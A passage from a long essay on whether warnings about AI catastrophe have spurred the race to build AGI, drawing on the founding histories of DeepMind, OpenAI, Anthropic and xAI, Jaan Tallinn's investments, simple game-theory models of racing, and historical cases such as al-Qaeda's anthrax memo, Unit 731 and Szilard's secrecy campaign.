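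Greenblatt's reply shows readers which assumption to examine, though it doesn't settle the matter. If the forecasters had shown their work only to trusted officials, those officials might have acted on the sloth model. Karnofsky had a similar motive for publishing, since he wanted critics to show him what he was getting wrong.

*Why EA biosecurity epistemics are whack*, a critical post from inside the effective altruism movement, argues that a lack of open discussion in biosecurity leads junior people to defer to senior ones without fully understanding their reasons. The post contrasts this with the thriving online debate about alignment. Conjecture, an AI safety company, sees more merit in secrecy. It grants that secrets can hurt productivity but argues that organizations with similar secrecy rules can talk more freely, because each knows what the other will keep to itself. That may well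 be right for groups that already agree there is a problem, but it doesn't help outsiders discover that the problem exists.

The best reply to the argument about recruits is that some of them will end up speeding up AI. Leake thinks the hard part of choosing where to donate is telling what lowers the chance of catastrophe from what raises it, and someone choosing a job faces the same difficulty. Let q be the share of recruits who end up helping developers, and suppose each of them does h times as much harm as a safety worker does good. Recruiting helps on balance only if

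*q < 1 / (1 + h)*

If a recruit who adds to the danger does as much harm as a recruit who reduces it does good, warnings help on balance as long as fewer than half of the recruits add to the danger. If a recruit who joins a developer does nine times as much harm as the other does good, the limit is one in ten.

Beren's description of the field suggests that h may be small. Far more people work on making AI capable than on making it safe, so one more person matters less in capabilities work than in safety work. But the recruit to worry about is the rare founder, like Amodei, rather than the average one.

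### Who would know without a warning

Silence leaves the public knowing less about what AI can do than the companies that build it and any government that monitors them. Beren warns that leaders who claim to have dangerous information can avoid questioning by saying they have reasons they can't share. They can also use such claims to threaten whistleblowers.

*My Mental Model of Infohazards*, by the pseudonymous MadHatter (2023), takes this much further. It argues that the number of people who know a secret is stable only at zero, one or everyone, and that nothing is all that dangerous if everyone knows how it works. MadHatter fears that if only governments or large corporations have capable language models, they could use them to manufacture public support for atrocities.

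Steven Byrnes replied by asking what should happen if a biologist found an easy way to make deadly new viruses with common equipment. MadHatter suggested telling the authorities and waiting 90 days, the custom among computer security researchers, "plus or minus a few decades". Byrnes would never publish the recipe, and he strongly opposes anything that would let millions of people make viruses more dangerous in their garages. But he strongly favours telling the public what such research is and why they should care about it.

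Byrnes has the stronger argument, and his distinction applies well to warnings about AI. People can demand a say over a dangerous technology without knowing how to build it. MadHatter's worry about who controls the models is a good reason to publish the warning, but not the method.

In the scenario *AI 2027*, the public first learns of the most dangerous AI system in October 2027, when a whistleblower leaks a memo to a newspaper. Congress issues subpoenas, 20% of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem, foreign leaders demand a pause, and the White House sets up a committee to oversee the company that built the system. But the company's rival is only two months behind, and some researchers and executives use this to argue against stopping.

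The story's writers therefore don't expect disclosure to remove the pressure to race, and they expect little public alarm beforehand. They predicted that only 4% of Americans would name AI as the top problem in a 2027 Gallup poll, even with AI systems able to hack by themselves, partly because companies would keep the scariest abilities secret. Climate change had recently scored 1%. Both AI figures are guesses, but 4% is low if warnings are supposed to work through public pressure.

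### Forecasts that fulfil themselves

If enough powerful people read that a race to superintelligence is coming, they may start one. Kokotajlo and colleagues anticipated this objection. They wrote that *AI 2027* "is not a recommendation or exhortation". In one footnote they denied trying to create a self-fulfilling prophecy and wrote, "we hope that what we depict does not come to pass!" In another, they rejected the idea that they were hyping AI.

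There is no reason to doubt these replies, but they are about intentions. In Karnofsky's story, the person who prompts the friend to build AI wants the opposite. Alexander, who rewrote *AI 2027* in a livelier style, wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* (2025) that he hoped it would make the team's timeline of three to five years "feel plausible". Karnofsky expects people to absorb that half of the message first. The team's long reply to critics covers tariffs, bottlenecks and Chinese competition, but not whether the scenario might encourage the race.

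*SE Gyges response to AI 2027* reproduces a hostile critique and replies to it. A defender cites a footnote and says Kokotajlo left OpenAI over safety concerns. The critic answers that leaving shows Kokotajlo seriously disagreed with the company on at least one point, but not that he stopped sharing its assumptions. On the critic's reading, *AI 2027* still treats who builds superintelligence first as vital, and its thriller plot about China overshadows the part about safety.

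A forecast of a race may or may not cause one, depending on what else the reader learns. For example, two rival countries might each prefer to slow down, but only if the other does too. The table gives invented values for one of them.

| | The rival slows down | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| It slows down | 10 | 0 |
| It races | 6 | 2 |

If a country thinks its rival will race with probability p, slowing down is worth 10(1 − p) to it on average and racing is worth 6 − 4p, so it races if p is above two thirds. If both countries start at 50%, both slow down. If a convincing forecast then raises both estimates to 70%, both race, and the forecast comes true.

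Now suppose that the same forecast also convinces them that a race by either country carries a risk of disaster for both, which costs each of them D whenever anyone races. Each country then races only if

*p > (4 + D) / (6 + D)*

With D at 4, the threshold rises from 67% to 80%, and a forecast that leaves both countries at 70% no longer starts a race. So if readers take in the warning's message about danger, it can cancel the harm done by the message about rivalry. But it can't make slowing down safe against a rival who is certain to race. However large D becomes, the threshold stays below 100%, because a country that holds back alone suffers the disaster anyway.

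This makes fatalism a bigger problem than excitement. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a review on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Soares works, praises the scenario's emphasis on recursive self-improvement and urges people to read it. But it calls the race ending the only realistic path in the scenario and says the slowdown ending relies on "wildly optimistic miracles". A head of government who believed that would put p close to 100% and race, even if frightened.

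Karnofsky responded to the charge by trying to choose his readers. He worried that his essays might excite the wrong people, so he picked a title about the century because he expected a distant time frame to appeal less to them. He wrote about AI systems with harmful goals before he wrote about how soon they might arrive. He accepted podcast invitations but didn't seek them, because he thought people who came to him would treat the subject in more depth. He doesn't claim to have struck the right balance.

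This is a weak version of Leake's policy, since it also relies on curious people being more careful than the rest, and it gives up some of the wide audience that a law or treaty would need. *AI 2027* aimed for a wide audience, and almost a million people visited its website within a few weeks.

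## Companies and governments that built after hearing the warnings

In Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse*, Émile P. Torres, a philosopher and historian who studies ideas about human extinction, argues that nobody did more to start the race to build AGI than the people who say AGI could kill everyone. They wrote the essays that popularized the idea, organized the conferences where early researchers met, and founded or funded several of the companies. Torres finds it plausible that there would be no race without them.

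This goes further than the claim about ambitious readers, because Torres mainly targets the people who issue the warnings. It also lumps together several kinds of help. A warning can give someone the idea of building AGI, or a reason to hurry. But a person who gives warnings can also introduce a founder to an investor or provide money, and in those cases the warning itself may have played little part.

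### DeepMind's first investor

DeepMind is the oldest case and probably the one that best supports Torres's argument. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded it in London in 2010 with the aim of building AGI. In 2006, Yudkowsky had started the Singularity Summit, an annual conference on the promise and dangers of AGI, with the engineer Ray Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel. Hassabis and Legg both spoke there in 2010. According to Torres, Hassabis followed Thiel to his mansion afterwards and asked for money to start DeepMind, and Thiel agreed. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* also reports that Yudkowsky helped introduce the founders to their first funder.

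Observer's *Google DeepMind's 3 Founders Are Now Shaping A.I. From Very Different Posts* (2026) reports that Thiel's fund paid $1.85 million for a quarter of DeepMind, while Huxiu's *DeepMind往事* (2026), a Chinese retrospective, gives $2.3 million for nearly half. Either sum was small but hard to find, so an introduction to a rich man who would take AGI seriously was very valuable. Huxiu describes people who wanted to start AI companies in 2010 as oddballs, and the summit as one of the places where they gathered. Altman recalled in an interview quoted by Fortune (2025) that even in 2014, people were afraid to talk to him because he wanted to start an AGI project.

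Hassabis and Legg already thought AGI might be possible when they came to the summit, where they gave talks about it. Software Engineering Daily's *Demis Hassabis and the Race to Build AI with Sebastian Mallaby* (2026), which features Hassabis's biographer, describes him as believing that AGI was achievable and that people should build it safely and deliberately. On these accounts, he got money from Yudkowsky's circle, but not the idea that AGI was possible.

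Legg's connection to Yudkowsky is older. He contributed to SL4, a mailing list that Yudkowsky created in 2001. Its description included "strategies to accelerate the Singularity", the moment when AI begins to redesign itself, so the list was partly for enthusiasts. If it helped lead Legg to build AI, Torres is right that Yudkowsky had an influence, but enthusiasm for self-improving AI is to blame, not warnings about it. Torres's article mostly doesn't separate what Yudkowsky wrote to promote the technology from what he wrote to stop it, as a history of his influence should.

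Legg understood the danger by 2011, when DeepMind was a year old and he wrote on LessWrong that AGI was his "number 1 risk for this century". He still works at DeepMind, as chief AGI scientist and head of its technical AGI safety teams.

Thiel comes closest to the ambitious reader of the original claim. According to Huxiu, he didn't believe in AGI but invested because he liked bets that most people rejected, and he hesitated to invest more once AI became fashionable after 2012. The talks about the danger that he had sponsored for years didn't deter him, but they don't seem to have convinced him that there was a great prize to win either. He has since turned against the people he once supported. Gizmodo reports that he told a private audience that the Antichrist of this century would be a Luddite who wants to stop all science, "someone like Greta or Eliezer". Huxiu's writer worked from a biography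 and a documentary and admits that the account is mainly gossip, so Thiel's motives for investing remain uncertain.

### Money that cares

Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, is the clearest example of someone persuaded by a warning. He told Manifold, the physicist Steve Hsu's podcast, in April 2026 that he came across Yudkowsky's essays in 2007 or 2008, while still at Skype and looking for something new to do. He wrote software to put them in order and emailed Yudkowsky. Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups* (2023) adds that the two talked for four hours in a restaurant at San Francisco airport in March 2009, and that Tallinn had been a sceptic until then. These are his own recollections, but his accounts, given three years apart, are consistent, and he has little reason to invent the scepticism.

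Tallinn then helped found the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI. He also invested in DeepMind and later in Anthropic, and by 2023 he had put more than $100 million into over a hundred start-ups. He explained to Semafor, "I want to displace money that doesn't care".

Investing in a company to displace careless owners works only under certain conditions. If a start-up wants to raise exactly $10 million and careless investors are ready to provide it all, a careful investor who puts in $1 million replaces $1 million of theirs. The company raises the same amount and has slightly better owners. But if the start-up can use as much money as it can get, it raises $11 million, and the careful investor has increased its funding by 10%. If the careful investor's shares don't bring any control, the better owners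 may make no difference to what the company does.

Tallinn joined DeepMind's second and third funding rounds and, by his own account, ended up with about 1% of the company, though Semafor reports that he also sat on its board. A 1% holding gives him little influence and makes it hard to blame him for much of what DeepMind became. Torres's description of him as crucial fits Anthropic better, because he led its $124 million first round and, according to Torres, put in $25 million himself.

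In April 2023 he told Semafor that "Plan A failed". The Future of Life Institute had just published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and neither Anthropic nor the other companies he had funded signed it. He complained that people in the industry worried in private but avoided acting in public. He thought Anthropic was far more careful than its rivals, but he wasn't sure that it, or anyone, should be working on such dangerous systems. Investors seldom tell reporters that their main strategy has failed, so this admission carries more weight than the reasons he gave for the strategy.

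Tallinn has also answered people who ask why he invests in a technology he fears. He disputes their assumption that AI would have arrived much more slowly without his money. But he accepts that the criticism is fair under functional decision theory, which asks people to choose as though they were also choosing for everyone who reasons as they do. One worried investor who stays out may change very little, but if all of them had done so, Anthropic would have lost some of its most prominent early backers. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who had long taken part in the same debates, declined a chance to invest in Anthropic.

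### Someone other than Google

The evidence about OpenAI is better because its founders' emails have come out. Elon Musk sued his co-founder Altman over the company and lost, but the suit made many of the emails public. OpenAI published others itself.

Musk was already worried about AI before Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in the summer of 2014. He had met Hassabis through Thiel, and according to Huxiu he put $5 million into DeepMind because he thought such an important tool should be in responsible hands. Hassabis had helped to persuade him by comparing DeepMind to the Manhattan Project and himself to J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that designed the bomb. Musk invested before Google bought DeepMind for about $650 million in early 2014. *Superintelligence* argues that AI far more capable than humans could escape their control, and it may have sharpened Musk's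 fears. Reportedly, he and Altman both read it, and both met Bostrom in 2015.

On 25 May 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that he had been thinking a lot about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and had concluded "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first, and he proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI". Musk replied the same evening that it was probably worth a conversation. A month later, Altman described the mission as creating the first general AI and using it to empower individuals, with safety as a "first-class requirement", and Musk agreed with all of it.

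Altman's reasoning depended on two beliefs. The first was that it mattered a great deal who built AGI, and he had certainly heard warnings that it did. That year he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". The second was that someone would build AGI whatever he did. If he hadn't believed that, the same fear would have been a reason to try to stop Google instead of competing with it.

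AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies the social effects of automated systems, criticizes many leading AI proponents for believing that AGI is inevitable. An acceleration warning doesn't have to include that belief, since someone can warn that a danger may come soon without claiming that nobody can prevent it. But many warnings make a short timeline sound inevitable, and a capable reader who accepts both the danger and the inevitability has a respectable reason to start an AI company.

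Musk had become afraid of DeepMind, a company he had funded. In February 2016 he wrote to his OpenAI colleagues that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be very bad news if it won, given its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". He may also have disliked losing, and the emails aren't enough to separate the two motives.

In a 2023 post that Torres quotes in lightly edited form, Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had got him and many others interested in AGI, had helped DeepMind to get funding, and "was critical in the decision to start OpenAI". He joked that Yudkowsky might deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for it. By then Yudkowsky was one of the best-known critics of companies like Altman's, so crediting him with helping to start the AGI race was a way to embarrass him. Torres admits that Altman was partly trolling but thinks he was right.

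In the email proposing the lab, Altman gave Google as the reason. Both statements could be true if Yudkowsky helped convince him that AGI was worth taking seriously and Google's purchase of DeepMind persuaded him to act when he did. But the email is stronger evidence, because Altman wrote it at the time, to someone he wanted to persuade, and not to score a point in an argument. Yudkowsky didn't want the credit. He has condemned OpenAI's launch as so harmful that nothing else its founders have done matters much by comparison.

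### Worry as a recruiting tool

The warnings gave OpenAI both a motive and a way to recruit researchers. Google and Facebook could pay them far more, but OpenAI could offer them a good cause.

Before OpenAI's launch, Musk wrote that the whole point of the announcement was to attract top talent. OpenAI first offered each member of the founding team a $175,000 salary, then raised it by $100,000 the day after the launch. A few months later, it hoped to hire a researcher who was receiving $800,000 a year at Facebook, much of it in shares. When Altman heard that DeepMind was preparing large counteroffers, he told Musk that the new recruits weren't worried, because DeepMind didn't have "do the right thing" on its side. The recruits had other reasons to join, such as a share in start-ups and the chance to work with one another, but some were evidently willing to take less money to work for people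 who seemed responsible.

In 2026, Tallinn described the same effect across the industry. He thinks that many heads of AI companies sincerely fear the technology, but he also sees a practical reason for them to say so. Their best staff understand that AI could get out of hand, and they don't respect a leader who dismisses the idea. As some evidence, he pointed to the billions that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, spent to attract researchers. Tallinn thinks Zuckerberg had to spend so much partly because he seemed dismissive. But Zuckerberg was also rushing to catch up with his rivals, which would have been expensive anyway.

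Warnings could therefore help builders even if no founder believed them. If enough talented people believe that AI is dangerous, any founder who repeats the warning can hire them for less money. The claim about ambitious readers misses this because it covers only what readers decide to do, not what kind of employer they will accept. Because founders can benefit from repeating warnings, their public expressions of fear are poor evidence of what they believe. Private emails are somewhat better evidence.

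OpenAI's founders privately planned some precautions. In November 2015, Altman told Musk that the bylaws would require the board's consent before the lab released any technology that might endanger humanity, and that employment contracts would mention this. But when precautions conflicted with building, the founders tended to put building first. In June 2015, when he and Musk had been preparing a letter about regulating AI, Altman suggested holding it back until the lab was under way.

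The following January, a correspondent warned Musk that publishing everything OpenAI made could increase the danger. Ilya Sutskever, one of the founders, replied to his colleagues that it would make sense to be less open as they got closer to building AI, but that sharing everything was the right strategy in the meantime, at least for recruitment. Musk replied "Yup", and they put off acting on the warning.

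### A third company

Amodei's explanation of why he helped found Anthropic in 2021 has some outside support. People familiar with the matter told Semafor that he and others left OpenAI partly because they thought it wasn't focused enough on safety. Tallinn contacted Amodei as soon as he heard Amodei was leaving.

The newsletter Thoughts in Between noted at the time that it had almost become conventional wisdom that start-ups couldn't compete with DeepMind and OpenAI on AGI. This start-up meant to compete, and it described itself as a safety company. Its investors included Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook who had given large sums to effective altruist projects. So people who feared AI funded a new competitor when most investors might have thought it was too late for one, and later entrants could see that it was still possible to enter the field.

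Tallinn told Semafor that he had been torn about Anthropic. A company focused on safety was a great thing to have, he said, but "this is proliferation". He didn't take a seat on its board because he thought it would conflict with his work at the Future of Life Institute. Instead he argued for giving one to Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of Yudkowsky's institute, whom he trusted to represent his worries. In 2026 he told Hsu that each investor had less of a voice as the company grew. That spring, Anthropic held back the release of Mythos, a highly capable model. Tallinn approved of the decision but had no direct part in it.

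The Mythos decision counts in favour of Anthropic's founders, although the company had already trained the model it held back. Tallinn had believed that competition left AI companies almost no freedom to restrain themselves. He called the delay the first serious counterexample and hoped it would ease the pressure on the others. He had also credited Anthropic with waiting to release its first chatbot until it had dealt with some safety concerns. Critics who share his fears reply that another strong competitor makes everyone else hurry, and that a few careful delays don't make up for that.

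Semafor's *AI industry's tight-knit leadership class reinforced* mentions a report that Hassabis was an early investor in Anthropic. If so, the head of one AI company helped fund a rival. Perhaps he thought a careful competitor was worth having, or perhaps he simply expected to make money.

Some recruits to these companies also found their safety work turning into work on AI capabilities. The post *What just happened?* argues that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic shifted the meaning of "alignment research" towards making AI more capable. Tallinn agrees that much of the safety community's technical research has helped capabilities. He says people working on AI can be fairly sure of having an impact but much less sure whether it will be good or bad.

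### Cautious people who build

In the founding histories, the same person is often both ambitious and cautious, whereas the original claim assumes that ambitious readers build and cautious readers stay passive. Musk already ran ambitious companies when he invested in DeepMind, and he seems to have been afraid of AI. Altman wanted to be first and thought that the technology might end humanity. Legg called AGI the century's greatest risk while trying to make it. The definitions of the two kinds of reader allow this overlap. From a warning, such people learn that the prize is enormous and also get a moral reason to pursue it.

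Musk funded or founded an AI developer three times after hearing the warnings. After investing in DeepMind, he backed OpenAI and promised to cover whatever part of its first billion dollars other donors didn't provide. In March 2023 he signed the Future of Life Institute's letter asking for a pause. Four months later he announced xAI, a company that trained its own advanced models. Torres presents signing the letter and then launching xAI as an obvious contradiction. It looks bad, particularly since Musk must have been preparing the company for some time before he announced it.

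But a sincere person could also sign the letter and start a company. Someone who wants everyone to stop may decide to compete after seeing that nobody will. Someone who wants rivals to stop while he catches up would act the same way. Musk gave up little by signing either way. Tallinn has explained that the institute chose six months partly to make it obvious that no pause would happen without government action, so it probably didn't expect the companies to comply.

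The worried founders argue that AI is coming anyway, so it would be better if a careful person got there first. Anyone with enough money or talent can make the same argument. Each of them may be right about their own character, but if ten people act on the argument, ten companies end up competing, and none of them can be very careful.

According to Tallinn, Hassabis planned for DeepMind to build a comfortable lead, stop at some point, and use up the lead making AI safer. The plan became unworkable once OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and others appeared, because researchers and ideas moved between the companies and they all stayed fairly close together.

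A rough calculation shows how quickly such a plan fails as more companies join. Suppose the companies' positions are scattered at random over a range of 24 months. With *n* companies, the leader is on average 24/(*n* + 1) months ahead of the next, which is eight months with two companies, six with three, and four with five. If making AI safe takes six months of work that can't be done any earlier, the leader can on average stop to do it without losing the lead when there are two companies, but not when there are five. A founder who enters the race to be the careful one therefore shortens the time that any other leader could stop for. Real companies' positions aren't random, and their leads are probably shorter than this because they copy one another.

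Founders also respond to earlier founders. Musk and Altman started OpenAI because they were afraid of Google and DeepMind, and Amodei's group left OpenAI because it disappointed them. If each company prompts half of another on average, one extra company eventually leads to a total of two (1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2). At a rate of 0.8, the total is five. This helps Torres's argument, because a small early push, such as Thiel's cheque to DeepMind, could have had large effects. But it also suggests that most later companies were reactions to existing rivals, so withholding a warning in 2021 would not have prevented those reactions.

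Some people who hear the warnings may be glad to see AI replace humanity, so the warnings wouldn't give them a reason to stop. Hsu asked Tallinn about rumours that some people at the core of the big AI companies would welcome this. Tallinn guessed that it was true of perhaps 10% or 15% of them, and recalled a fairly well-known researcher telling him not to worry, because humans are a disposable species.

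Builders who fear AI may do less harm than those who don't, if their fear leads them to delay a release, pay for a safety team or argue for regulation. Nobody knows how much less, because nobody can observe how less worried founders would have competed.

### Founders are a biased sample

Torres names four founders of AI companies who have voiced fears that AI could wipe out humanity: Legg, Altman, Musk and Amodei. How strongly this suggests that the warnings led them to start those companies depends on how common the same fears were among similar people who didn't start AI companies.

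Suppose that, when these four were getting started, 80% of the people who thought AGI was achievable had also heard that it might be fatal. Then, even if hearing this made nobody more likely to start a company, there would be a 41% chance (0.8 to the fourth power) that all four founders had heard it. If only 20% had heard it, the chance would be about 0.2%, and the coincidence would need explaining. The true share was probably high, because few people took AGI seriously and many of them went to the same summit and read the same websites. So a good part of the overlap that Torres documents may come from how small the community was.

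The method also misses people who read the warnings and did something other than build AI, because biographers don't write about them. Some went to work for Yudkowsky's institute or on policy, and a great many presumably did nothing. A list of everyone who attended the Singularity Summits from 2006 to 2012, with what each did over the next ten years, would be much more useful than another founder's biography.

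The quotations also come too late to show what these people were like before a warning reached them. Legg's remark about the greatest risk of the century dates from 2011, at least several years after he first read Yudkowsky. Altman's blog post is from the year he co-founded OpenAI. Huxiu mentions that Hassabis had already made several million pounds from a games studio, which shows that he was enterprising but not what he would have done about AGI. The best evidence we have of someone's earlier views is Tallinn's scepticism before 2009, and he later funded both sides.

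Torres's case is strongest on the role of a particular circle of people, whose members made introductions for, funded and founded several of the most important AI companies, as their own emails and interviews confirm. The case that warnings mattered is weaker, since much of what the circle supplied was money and contacts. Torres also claims that there would be no race without these people, but establishing that requires knowing what Google and others would have done by themselves.

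Torres also argues that politicians shouldn't listen to the people responsible for the mess, comparing them to someone who drills a hole in a boat and then offers to be captain. But people who helped cause a danger can still be right about it. The comparison is fair to a founder who asks for rules that only his own company could easily meet. It is less fair to Tallinn, who has said publicly that he failed and has asked governments to limit the computing power that companies can use, including those he invested in.

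### Governments

Governments are harder to study because officials don't usually say publicly which essay changed their minds. Some founders compared their private companies to a government project. Hassabis likened DeepMind to the Manhattan Project when he was raising money, and Altman used the same comparison in his email to Musk. Some people who have heard the warnings think a government should run such a project instead.

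In the article about Tallinn, Semafor's reporter doubted that regulation could stop a dangerous AI, because building one might soon require only a laptop. He thought AI would be easier to control if the US government were at the forefront of developing it, and suggested hiring leading researchers to work in national laboratories. Karnofsky worried about officials who hear only that AI is powerful, but this reporter had listened to one of the most worried people in the field, took the danger seriously, and still recommended that the state build AI. However, if a laptop will soon be enough, a government that is ahead of everyone else still can't control what people do with their laptops.

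Leopold Aschenbrenner made a much more detailed case in *Situational Awareness* (2024), a long essay he published after leaving a safety team at OpenAI. He thought AI could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. Huge numbers of copies could then make a decade of progress in a year or less, he argued, and nobody yet knew how to control the resulting systems. He also urged the United States to stay ahead of China, and expected the government to take charge of AI development within a few years. By the time the essay came out, he had founded an investment firm focused on AGI.

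The essay both warns of acceleration and argues for the competition frame. Aschenbrenner wanted a large American lead partly because it would leave time to make AI safe. This is Hassabis's plan with a country in place of a company, and it has the same weakness, since it works only if China is far behind, stays there, and doesn't respond to the American effort by speeding up. But a government can protect a lead in ways a company can't, such as by controlling chip exports and defending better against espionage, so the plan may be less hopeless for a country than it was for DeepMind.

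The essay may or may not have changed any government's plans. An official who already wanted to race would find it useful to quote, because its writer came from a leading AI company and knew about the dangers.

In April 2026 Tallinn was rather gloomy about how governments had responded. He had tried for some time, directly and through the Future of Life Institute, to persuade legislators to regulate AI as they regulate other risky industries, but had made little progress with the current US administration. He considered the US government the most powerful player in AI but deeply conflicted, because almost all of its economic and competitive advantage in the field comes from the companies it would have to restrain. He had therefore begun to put more effort into creating public demand for rules.

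If Tallinn is right, a government can take part in the race without a Manhattan Project. It can let its companies compete, decline to slow them down, and get much of the benefit of a state programme while investors pay for it. The warnings needn't have caused this, since a government that had never heard of recursive self-improvement might also be reluctant to restrain its most successful industry. On his account, the warnings failed to overcome that reluctance.

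He was less sure about China. He thought its officials said reasonable things about cooperation, but he couldn't tell what lay behind them. Hsu had recently visited Tsinghua University in Beijing and met some of China's leading AI researchers, who seemed to him less convinced than Americans that AGI was near. He thought that if Chinese leaders came to believe in the danger, they would find it natural to restrain their companies, because people there are used to the government having that power.

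The same visit could support a more worrying conclusion. If Chinese leaders don't yet think AGI is near, a warning that convinces them it is could start them racing before it convinces them that racing is dangerous. Hsu was also reporting researchers' opinions, and Tallinn doesn't count the Chinese companies as independent players. The opinions that matter are those of a few people at the top of the government, whom neither man had interviewed.

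Tallinn described countries other than the United States and China as asleep at the wheel. Most people and most of the world's economic resources are in those countries, so they could have considerable bargaining power if they used it. He had seen one sign of change on the day of the interview, when several people outside the United States contacted him to ask about Mythos, an alarming AI model. He implied that seventeen years of arguments had brought him few such enquiries.

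## Whether ambitious actors would have learned without the warnings

The founders' emails show that people who had heard the warnings went on to build AI, but not what they would have done without the warnings. The history of weapons offers better evidence, because invasions and opened state archives have exposed private messages in which people told colleagues where an idea had come from.

### The memo on the Kabul computer

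After American-led forces entered Afghanistan in 2001, the journalist Alan Cullison bought two computers in Kabul from a seller who said they came from the office of Muhammad Atef, the head of al-Qaeda's military committee. The files included a message about chemical and biological weapons, dated 15 April 1999, from Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy. According to the Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program*, Zawahiri told Atef that "we only became aware of them when the enemy drew our attention to them". The enemy had done this, he wrote, by worrying again and again about how easy such weapons were to make.

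Zawahiri's case closely matches Bostrom's attention hazard. He noted that the enemy had been thinking about these weapons since before the First World War, and he was learning about them from published books and journals such as *Science* that he could have read years earlier. He may have been thinking of William Cohen, the US defence secretary, who in November 1997 held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television and said that the same amount of anthrax, spread over Washington, would kill half the population. A photograph of Cohen with the sugar was reportedly found in Afghanistan.

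But al-Qaeda was looking for such weapons before Zawahiri wrote. It already had a committee on weapons of mass destruction in the early 1990s, and Harmouch (2026) attributes its work on them to a longstanding ambition. George Tenet, a former director of the CIA, traced al-Qaeda's interest to 1995, when the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway. The Jamestown Foundation's *Al-Qaeda's WMD Strategy Prior to the U.S. Intervention in Afghanistan* mentions frustration with a stalled nuclear programme as another possible reason for turning to biology. According to the Long War Journal (2005), al-Qaeda's weapons maker Abu Khabab had been working independently before April 1999, possibly for Egyptian Islamic Jihad, the group Zawahiri led. If so, Zawahiri was exaggerating when he wrote "we only became aware".

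None of this shows that the warnings were harmless. Zawahiri fits the definition of an ambitious reader unusually well, since he wanted a weapon before he heard them, and they seem to have influenced which one he chose. Bostrom's argument is about this kind of search. The other evidence changes the estimate of how long the search would have lasted without the warnings. The Tokyo attack had been on the news all over the world, so he might have had the same idea within a few years, or even months.

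The project achieved very little. It began with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000. Abdur Rauf Ahmed, the Pakistani microbiologist whom Zawahiri recruited, couldn't get a disease-causing strain of anthrax and complained about money. Zawahiri dropped him in 2000. His successor had only a bachelor's degree, and the invasion forced al-Qaeda to abandon its laboratory. Aum Shinrikyo had far more money and also failed with anthrax. The worried officials had therefore exaggerated how simple the work was, which may have led al-Qaeda to waste its time. This outcome was lucky, because a group with better scientists could have acted on the same warnings and succeeded.

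The memo is also famous because it is unusual. Cohen gave his warning on national television, and the evidence about one hostile viewer survives because a journalist happened to buy the computer that held it. Nobody has comparable evidence about the groups that heard the warning and ignored it, or the officials who improved their defences because of it.

### A ban as a recommendation

When governments ban a weapon, they also reveal that they fear it. The Geneva Protocol, signed in June 1925, prohibited the use of poison gas and bacteria in war. According to *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol* (2025), a review article, the Japanese army doctor Shiro Ishii read the Japanese delegation's report on the protocol and concluded that biological weapons must have great potential, because otherwise nobody would have prohibited them. Ishii later ran Unit 731, which experimented on prisoners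 in occupied Manchuria and killed an estimated 3,000 of them at its main site. Estimates of the deaths and casualties from Japan's germ warfare across Asia range from tens of thousands to hundreds of thousands.

The story that the Geneva Protocol first convinced Ishii of the value of biological weapons is often repeated as a parable, but historians are more careful with it. Tsuneishi (2005), in *Unit 731 and the Japanese Imperial Army's Biological Warfare Program*, introduces the claim with the words "It is said". Sheldon Harris, in *Japanese Biomedical Experimentation During the World-War-II Era*, writes that Ishii was a convert to biological warfare by 1926, which fits the protocol's 1925 date. But he attributes the conversion to Ishii's ultranationalism and desire to advance his career, and doesn't give the protocol as a motive.

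Ishii's own account of his motives would also be unreliable. According to *Shirō Ishii*, an entry in Kris Yotam's wiki, he told American interrogators that his tour of foreign laboratories had included the United States and Canada, but later investigators found that he had visited neither. Tsuneishi, however, describes the tour as a study of American and European facilities.

Other countries got the same idea in other ways. The review dates the Soviet programme to as early as 1925, and Britain set up a committee on microbiological warfare in 1936 because of intelligence reports about Germany, whose programme stayed small and scattered. Ishii also studied foreign efforts and told his superiors that Japan would fall behind if it did nothing, an argument an ambitious officer could have made without any treaty.

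But the treaty could have helped Ishii win support. Both he and Zawahiri needed other people's backing. Zawahiri was writing to the head of the military committee and mentioned their earlier discussions about hiring a specialist. Ishii needed generals to give him money, staff and a site. A person who already wants a weapon may learn nothing from an enemy's fear, yet still use it to persuade a sceptical superior. Asking whether the ambitious reader would have learned of the idea anyway is therefore too narrow, because the warning may matter most to whoever controls the budget.

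This may not have been decisive for Ishii. Harris describes him as a spellbinding advocate with powerful friends, including a former surgeon general, so he might have got his laboratory even with weaker arguments.

### The letter to Roosevelt

In 1939, the readers of a warning feared that a rival would build a weapon, and they ended up building it themselves. The physicist Leo Szilard had been worrying about nuclear chain reactions since 1933, and he tried to deal with the danger by keeping technical results out of print and alerting a friendly government.

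The historian Spencer Weart reconstructed the campaign for secrecy from the participants' papers and interviews in *Scientists with a secret* (1976). When news of nuclear fission reached New York in January 1939, Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep quiet about further work. Fermi answered "Nuts!" Both men thought they were being conservative. Fermi wanted to play down a remote possibility, whereas Szilard wanted to assume that the bomb was possible and take precautions.

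The important question was whether a splitting uranium atom releases enough neutrons to split others. Szilard persuaded the Columbia group, a laboratory in Washington and the editor of the main American physics journal to support withholding results from publication, and two prominent British physicists promised their support. Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris refused. They doubted that everyone would respect such a pact and feared that rivals would publish first, and an inaccurate American press release had made them think that someone already had. On 22 April 1939 the journal *Nature* published their estimate of three to four neutrons per fission.

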